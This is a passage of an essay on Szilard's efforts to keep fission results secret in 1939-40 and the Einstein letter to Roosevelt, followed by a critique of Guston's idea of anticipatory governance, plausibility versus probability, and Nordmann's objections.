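Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University in New York, had also seen that fission might release neutrons and make a chain reaction possible. Szilard asked Fermi's colleague Isidor Rabi to tell him that they should keep this secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why, he said a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, which he put at 10 per cent when Rabi asked what he meant. Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote if it means we may die of it, and that he would get excited if a doctor gave him those odds of dying from pneumonia.

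Szilard thought that both he and Fermi wanted to be conservative. For Fermi this meant playing down the possibility, and for Szilard it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. A precaution is worth its cost C if

p × r × L > C

where p is the chance of the disaster, L is the loss it would bring, and r is the share of the expected loss that the precaution would prevent. Rabi's reply concerns p and L, and on those he was surely right. With a German atomic bomb as the possible loss, 10 per cent is a large number.

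But Fermi could have accepted all this and still opposed secrecy. According to Weart, he regarded publication as basic to scientific morality, which makes C high. Bohr doubted that physicists could keep important results from military experts, which makes r low. Szilard therefore needed to show both that the danger was real and that secrecy would work. The argument also required prediction, since it depended on a stated probability.

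### The attempt to withhold publication

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whom he expected to be working on the same question, and suggested that physicists might have to stop publishing on it. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later and didn't mention secrecy. In early March Szilard and Walter Zinn confirmed in one afternoon that fission releases neutrons. They used a gram of radium that Szilard had rented with $2,000 borrowed from an inventor. Szilard and Teller then argued for secrecy. Fermi disagreed but accepted the majority's decision, and the Columbia physicists asked the *Physical Review* to hold back their papers.

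Joliot's group had meanwhile published the same discovery. Szilard pointed out that the crucial number, how many neutrons each fission releases, was still unpublished. By early April he and his friends had won over two leading British physicists, including Blackett, as well as a rival laboratory in Washington and the editor of the *Physical Review*. Even Bohr had agreed to co-operate. Joliot refused, cabling that the proposal was reasonable but came too late because the American press had already reported the Washington laboratory's work. That report concerned delayed neutrons, which were too few to sustain a chain reaction. According to Weart, the French also refused because they thought power stations were much closer than bombs, feared losing credit and funding to their rivals, and saw the plan as the private scheme of two refugees.

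On 22 April the French published an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Within days, German physicists had written to the education ministry and the War Office, and a conference in Germany had decided to secure the country's uranium. In Britain, Thomson warned his government. Scientists in several countries were responding to one published result, just as Polanyi described in his account of mutual adjustment, and this was why a single refusal could defeat the plan.

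Szilard tried again in 1940, with more success. He held back his own paper on how to build a reactor, and persuaded Columbia to withhold Fermi's measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them. German scientists measured carbon themselves, got the wrong answer, and turned to heavy hydrogen, of which they never had enough. By that summer, American journals were sending fission papers to a committee of physicists before publication. Weart thinks that publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. MIRI more cautiously concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but that it fell far behind for other reasons as well. Polanyi could accept either judgement, because he had always allowed that people can damage science, and withholding a measurement from the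 Germans did not guide anyone towards a benefit.

### The letter to Roosevelt

In the summer of 1939 Szilard and the physicist Eugene Wigner wanted to keep the uranium of the Belgian Congo out of German hands. They went to Einstein, who knew the Belgian queen. Until then he had not heard that a chain reaction might be possible. The plan grew into a letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August, which Szilard drafted and Einstein signed. In it they warned that one bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port, but they asked for little more than an official to keep in touch with the physicists. Roosevelt received the letter on 11 October and set up a committee on uranium, and early in 1940 the military provided $6,000.

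The US government's history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, gives a small group of foreign-born physicists around Szilard much of the credit for the first efforts to obtain government support. Guston goes further, saying that "someone must have envisioned the completed puzzle" for the Manhattan Project to exist, and that Szilard was that person. Wellerstein, however, told Grace that the letter made little difference to when the United States built the bomb. He placed the turning point in 1941, when British scientists persuaded Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, that a bomb was feasible. MIRI also finds no sign that Roosevelt's committee caused the later acceleration.

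The British work had begun partly because of the French paper of April 1939. If Wellerstein is right, that paper, which Szilard had failed to keep from being published, may have done more to bring about the American bomb than his letter did. Still, Szilard helped to start government research on fission and worked with Fermi on the first reactor. He had feared atomic bombs since 1934, but he helped his own side build one because he feared a German bomb most.

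### Who listened

Soddy had more success in persuading the public than Guston suggests. In 1930 Millikan was still angry with Soddy for raising the "hobgoblin" of dangerous atomic energy, and he would probably not have attacked the idea if nobody believed it. Soddy's ideas also reached Szilard through Wells. But his later economic and political theories "gained no general acceptance", as even his official Nobel biography says.

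Guston uses only the pre-war Soddy as a model for scientists. This is awkward, because Soddy warned of atomic war in November 1915, during the First World War, and Guston counts his "three decades" before the bomb from about that date. Before the war, Soddy had raised one false alarm about the planet and then written mainly about the benefits of atomic energy. Guston could easily fix this by extending the model to the end of the war, since Soddy lost most of his standing after that.

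The reaction of other physicists in 1939 is more troubling for Guston. After forty years of talk about atomic energy, fission still surprised nearly all of them. When Bohr heard the explanation, he said, "Oh, what fools we have been!" At the American Physical Society's meeting in Washington at the end of April, physicists openly discussed whether a bomb could wreck New York. Badash and colleagues found no record of anyone there raising a moral objection. They did find refusals to work on such a weapon, but mostly from 1942 or later. Their explanation is that physicists in 1939 thought a bomb was a job for the next generation, feared Hitler more than the weapon, and had no professional habit of thinking about consequences.

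So scientists can discuss a danger for decades without preparing for it. Earlier discussion was mostly about how much energy atoms held and whether anyone could release it. Few people had asked who should decide what to do if someone succeeded. Rutherford came close in a 1936 lecture. He doubted that even imaginative scientists could foresee the final effects of a discovery, except in rare cases, and proposed that the government set up a "Prevision Committee" to judge when new applications might harm the public.

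## How governance can anticipate without predicting

Rutherford's Prevision Committee would have had to decide which possible uses of a discovery deserved its time. Guston thinks people can make such decisions by asking whether an outcome is plausible, without forecasting it. Calling the atomic bomb plausible in 1915 would have meant only that scientists knew enough about the atom to take the possibility seriously. People could then have worked out what to do about a bomb without predicting one or estimating its odds.

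Guston (2010), in *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, traces "anticipation" to the Latin for taking something into possession beforehand, and insists that it is not a synonym for "predict", "expect" or "foresee". The word's history gives him some support, since Nerlich (2014), in *Anticipation and prediction*, quotes a writer of 1548 who used it for an early payment. But she concludes that "anticipation" and related words overlap in meaning. Guston calls one part of his programme "foresight", and the *Oxford English Dictionary*'s first definition of that word is foreseeing "what must happen".

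People can be good at prediction and bad at anticipation. The philosopher Nordmann, in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, describes physics students who had to run across a basketball court and drop a ball so that it bounced on a marked spot. They knew the law of inertia, but many let go directly above the spot, and the ball carried on past it. Basketball players can hit the spot without relying on the law. But the example doesn't show that people can anticipate without predicting, because a player's practised sense of where the ball will land is presumably a prediction too, even if the player can't put it into words.

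### Plausibility in Polanyi and in Guston

Polanyi used plausibility to explain how scientists decide what to ignore. In *The Republic of Science*, he made it the first test a contribution must pass, ahead of scientific value and originality. Without it, he thought, "cranks, frauds and bunglers" would swamp the journals. His example was some simple experiments that Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, published in 1947. They seemed to show hydrogen atoms passing up to a hundred electronvolts each to a metal wire. Chemical reactions release only a few electronvolts per atom, and Polanyi thought the result, if true, would have been far more revolutionary than fission. The physicists he asked could find no fault with the experiments, but none of them believed the results or thought them worth checking. Polanyi judged that they had missed nothing by ignoring them. He accepted that scientists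 sometimes suppress good work by applying this test, and thought the risk unavoidable.

Guston misses this passage. He writes that Polanyi (1967), in *The growth of science in society*, retreated from his focus on prediction and introduced plausibility. But Polanyi had already used plausibility in 1962, in the same essay as the radio story, to address which claims scientists should take seriously now. His claim about prediction concerns what research will lead to. The two views are compatible, and he held both at once. In the 1967 passage that Guston quotes, Polanyi does stress that the judgement of plausibility is tacit, meaning that scientists make it by intuition and cannot demonstrate that it is right.

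Guston also takes three signs of plausibility from Polanyi's 1967 essay: exactness, importance to the rest of science and intrinsic interest. He says that only exactness was in doubt with Soddy's bomb. In 1962, however, Polanyi had treated these as the components of scientific value, which he distinguished from plausibility. Under that earlier scheme, Soddy's bomb would be plausible if it fitted what scientists already believed. For most of the period, they knew of no way to make such a bomb work, but nothing they knew ruled it out.

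According to Guston, Polanyi's 1967 example was Immanuel Velikovsky, who held that Jupiter had thrown out a comet that caused many of the events in the Hebrew Bible and then became the planet Venus. Velikovsky predicted that Venus would be very hot and have an atmosphere rich in hydrocarbons. Guston says that the Mariner 2 spacecraft confirmed both predictions, yet most scientists still regarded Velikovsky as a crank.

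Guston dates Velikovsky's theory to the early 1960s, but Velikovsky published it in 1950, well before Mariner 2 flew past Venus in December 1962. He was right only about the planet's heat, not its atmosphere, which is almost entirely carbon dioxide, with clouds of sulphuric acid. The case still supports Polanyi, because a correct prediction gives a theory little support when there are better explanations of the same fact. The thick carbon dioxide atmosphere explains why Venus is hot without Velikovsky's claim that the planet came from Jupiter.

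Guston wants a more generous test of plausibility than Polanyi's. He points out that "plausible" comes from the Latin for deserving applause, so plausibility is for an audience to judge. In terms of the jigsaw, an outcome is plausible once enough pieces are face up to suggest the whole picture, and Guston wants people to start asking about the tiger at that point.

The appeal to an audience is risky, since Velikovsky's book was a best-seller. But Guston has good reason to set a lower standard, because he uses plausibility for a different purpose. Polanyi's scientists are deciding what to believe and publish, and if they are too generous, the journals fill up with rubbish. Guston's citizens and scientists are only deciding what to discuss, so a false alarm just wastes some time. How low the standard should be depends on what they intend to do next.

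### Whether anticipation can do without probability

Guston suggested in 2010 that plausibility might be a complement "or even alternative" to probability in judging visions of the future. He also admitted that scholars had not developed the concept very far. An invented example shows how much it can do. Suppose that preparing for a disaster costs 1, that the disaster would cost 1,000, and that preparation would avert a tenth of the loss. By the rule that applied to Szilard's dispute with Fermi, preparation pays if

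p × 0.1 × 1,000 > 1

which means that p, the chance of the disaster, must exceed 1 per cent.

People who put the chance of the disaster at 3 per cent and at 30 per cent should both prepare, and they don't have to settle their disagreement first. To this extent Guston is right that nobody needs an exact forecast. But anyone who puts the chance at one in 10,000 should save the money, even though all three might call the disaster plausible. Deciding whether to prepare therefore requires some judgement of likelihood, even if it is only that the chance is above or below 1 per cent.

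Guston could reply that talking takes few resources. If a first discussion costs 0.01 and would avert a hundredth of the loss, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of the loss exceeds one in 1,000. So people can reasonably start talking about a tiger on much weaker evidence than they would need to build a cage.

He could also say that his programme is not meant for any particular danger. If there were ten separate dangers, each with a 0.2 per cent chance and each as costly as the disaster above, preparing for any one of them would cost 1 and save only 0.2 on average. But a single preparation that cost 1 and worked equally well against all ten would save 2 on average. This is probably the best argument for building general capacities, because it requires only a rough judgement about a whole group of dangers. However, it assumes that general preparation works about as well as specific preparation,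 which is often untrue.

Neither reply gives a way to choose among plausible dangers when there isn't enough money to guard against them all, and Guston offers no rule for ranking them. Public discussion can help settle how bad an outcome would be and who would suffer from it, but it is a poor way to find out how likely the outcome is. Planners who ignored likelihood and guarded against the worst outcome anyone found plausible might, in 1903, have had to guard against Soddy's scenario of the planet exploding.

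Guston's centre had to make such a choice. It proposed research on four themes: privacy and security, human enhancement, environmental health and safety, and equity. When the National Science Foundation awarded it $6.2 million instead of the $13 million it requested, the centre dropped the last two, although it later brought equity back in another form. Guston attributes the cuts to the budget but doesn't explain why the centre chose those two themes. Part of the reason may have been that other US programmes were studying the safety of nanomaterials. The centre still had to judge which themes mattered most, and it couldn't do that on plausibility alone.

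### Foresight, engagement and integration

Guston divides anticipatory governance into three capacities. One is foresight, which means considering several possible futures without treating any of them as the expected one. Researchers at a centre at Arizona State wrote short scenes about possible nanotechnologies, drawing on the scientific literature. Scientists in the field checked the scenes for technical mistakes, and the centre distributed them for discussion in classrooms and elsewhere. The centre also ran workshops on future scenarios, including one with a laboratory developing a table-top device that would use a little blood, urine or saliva to detect disease before symptoms appeared. According to Guston, the laboratory's scientists changed the focus of their research as a result.

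In engagement, members of the public are meant to form opinions about a technology before they can buy it, and scientists are meant to listen as well as explain. The centre's largest attempt was the National Citizens' Technology Forum in spring 2008, when groups of lay people in six places across the United States deliberated about nanotechnology and human enhancement. Guston thinks the forum showed that ordinary citizens can make discerning judgements about an emerging technology. He grants that worries about its online sessions and its demands on participants were reasonable. He also asks who would run such a forum to influence policy directly, which the centre had not tried to do.

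Integration means natural and social scientists working as partners, with neither simply serving the other. In one project, ten doctoral students carried out twenty studies inside laboratories in North America, Western Europe and East Asia, trying to influence the work as well as observe it. Guston reports that the scientists typically became more aware of their choices and changed some of their practices.

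Guston argues that these activities have to go together. Citizens need scenarios to discuss, and social scientists need to know what citizens value before they can bring those values into a laboratory. This is sensible, but it gives whoever writes the scenarios a good deal of power. In a later article, *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), Guston responds to the criticism that the public knows almost nothing about nanotechnology. If so, what citizens say about it will depend heavily on what the organisers have told them. He also responds to critics who say that nanotechnology is too vague to govern and that social scientists who work so closely with technologists come to share their hubris. He concludes that anticipatory governance may not be a complete solution, but it can help to push technology in a more humane direction.

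### The American nanotechnology programme

Guston got a chance to try this out in the United States, where the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003 set up a programme of research on the social side of nanotechnology and required the National Science Foundation's large nanotechnology centres to address the subject. The Act also required regular public input, for instance through citizens' panels. It called for research on social, ethical and environmental concerns to be part of nanotechnology research itself, but only "insofar as possible", which leaves reluctant laboratories plenty of room to avoid it.

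The Foundation had planned a single centre for the study of nanotechnology in society, but it split the money between centres at Arizona State and the University of California, Santa Barbara. Guston says the two received roughly $25 million over ten years, and that social and ethical research received less than 1 per cent of the billions the government was spending on nanotechnology. The legal requirements had uneven effects. *The larger world of nano*, in Physics Today, reports that some large nanotechnology centres did not engage constructively with social scientists, but that others did, including one at the University of Massachusetts Amherst.

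It is hard to say how much the Arizona centre achieved. In 2012 Guston claimed only that such efforts "may begin to change" how scientists talk about their responsibilities and make some of their decisions. The workshop on the diagnostic device is better evidence than a change in how scientists talk, because the researchers changed what they were working on. But it is one case, Guston's own centre reported it, and the new focus may not have been an improvement.

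*An assessment of engaged social science research in nanoscale science and engineering* (Radatz, Reinsborough and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the centre's work after its funding had ended, to assess whether social scientists can make research communities more reflective and more responsive to society's concerns. Guston was one of the reviewers, so the assessment was not independent. Reflection and responsiveness also matter less to his argument than preventing harm. Scientists may reflect more on their work and still make the same decisions, and even a changed decision may not prevent harm. The best test would compare similar laboratories with and without social scientists and follow what each produced.

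Guston found that neither of the two main synthetic biology efforts in the United States had built much capacity for anticipation. He points to the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 as a model for wider change. After the Act, American universities took up the commercial use of research in earnest, partly because they could earn unrestricted income from patents. Anticipation has no similar reward, and Guston says that finding the right incentives is still a problem.

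### Nordmann's objections

Nordmann agrees that it is good to be prepared, but denies that this requires any knowledge of what the future may hold, "no matter how tentative or qualified". He worries that people start to treat an imagined future as half real. For example, the observation that neuroscience is making progress can soon lead an ethics committee to discuss how to protect privacy from mind-reading machines, even though these depend on a series of breakthroughs that nobody has made. Nordmann argues that merely calling a scenario a "possible future" privileges it over other ways of arranging society, and leaves people either to brace for it or to try to stop it.

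Guston can reply that this is why he wants several scenarios rather than one. People who have discussed four incompatible futures are unlikely to think that any of them is inevitable. But all four may share an assumption, such as that the technology will work. Guston wrote scenes about nanotechnology because products already on sale showed little of the revolutionary potential that justified most of the investment. His scenarios therefore began from the promoters' promises. Nordmann thinks people should question those promises first, and he seems right.

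Nordmann also says that gazing at the future distracts people from the present. His example is fracking, the extraction of oil and gas by fracturing rock. The idea was not new, but it surprised policy makers because they expected the latest science to determine where energy would come from. The example is weaker against Guston than it seems, because those policy makers had fixed on one forecast, which is the mistake he warns against. Nordmann quotes Guston's own reply, that an "ethical ostrich" who looks only at the present may help to perpetuate its injustices. Still, attention is limited, and the Arizona centre made the kind of choice Nordmann fears when it ran short of money and kept its work on human enhancement but dropped environmental health and safety.

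Nordmann's remaining complaint is that anticipation encourages an illusion of control. The Collingridge dilemma is that early on, nobody knows what a technology will do, and by the time they know, it is too well established to change. Nordmann thinks it is hubris to suppose that experts can find the right moment in between. Guston's definition of anticipatory governance does suggest that such a moment exists, since it includes managing technologies while that is still possible. But people can influence something without controlling it. Szilard did not control nuclear physics, but he may have made a difference when he persuaded Columbia to withhold the measurement on carbon in 1940.

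Nordmann adds that people who live with a new technology will have different values from ours, so it is paternalistic to judge it on their behalf. The same objection applies to every lasting decision, including the decision to let developers go ahead.

Nordmann would still have people be vigilant. Firefighters train for an aeroplane hitting a nuclear power station because they know from experience that aeroplanes crash. He thinks people should similarly prepare for what can happen in the world they know, learn from history how often plans go wrong, and watch the results of what they do. This is good advice, but it would have been little help with the atomic bomb. In 1915 the bomb depended on discoveries that nobody had made, just as mind-reading machines do now, so by Nordmann's rule Soddy should not have tried to anticipate it.

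Guston argues that people can imagine a different world and ask whether they would want to live in it, without asking whether it will come about. Szilard did something like this when he read Wells's novel as fiction and later saw what it meant for the chain reaction. But he was almost alone in making the connection, and a government can hardly rely on a physicist happening to have read a relevant novel.

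### Later uses of the idea

Guston's three capacities have spread well beyond nanotechnology. According to Stilgoe and Guston's *Responsible research and innovation*, Stilgoe and others built on them in 2013 to create a framework for "responsible innovation", with anticipation as one of its four parts. Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council adopted a version of it. The European Commission also took up responsible innovation, partly to avoid another public rejection like that of genetically modified crops. That motive fits poorly with Guston's aims, because an official who wants the public to accept a technology has already decided what the public ought to say.

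The idea has since reached governments and medicine. The OECD's *Anticipatory Innovation Governance* (2020) introduced a project with governments around the world and, like Guston, defined its subject as a "broad-based capacity". *Amplifying the call for anticipatory governance* (Nelson, Selin and colleagues, 2022), which Guston co-authored, made the case in a bioethics journal with support from the US genome research institute. The McGuinness Institute's *Anticipatory Governance* (2026), a chart for policy makers, contrasts governments that act on weak early signals with those that wait for headlines and then rush to respond. It recommends repeated reviews against the latest evidence, which is similar to Nordmann's vigilance.

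Some scholars doubt that these exercises keep the future as open as Guston hopes. Aykut and colleagues argue that experts who study the future simplify it to make it manageable, and so risk narrowing what people think politics could achieve. Muiderman studied anticipation in sustainability projects around the world and found that most foresight practitioners combined probable futures with merely plausible ones and with futures that different groups imagine for themselves. But the resulting policies were still rather technocratic and oriented towards prediction, which Muiderman regards as a failing. Habit may be part of the reason, but officials may also need some idea of which futures are likely when they have to divide a budget among many plausible ones.
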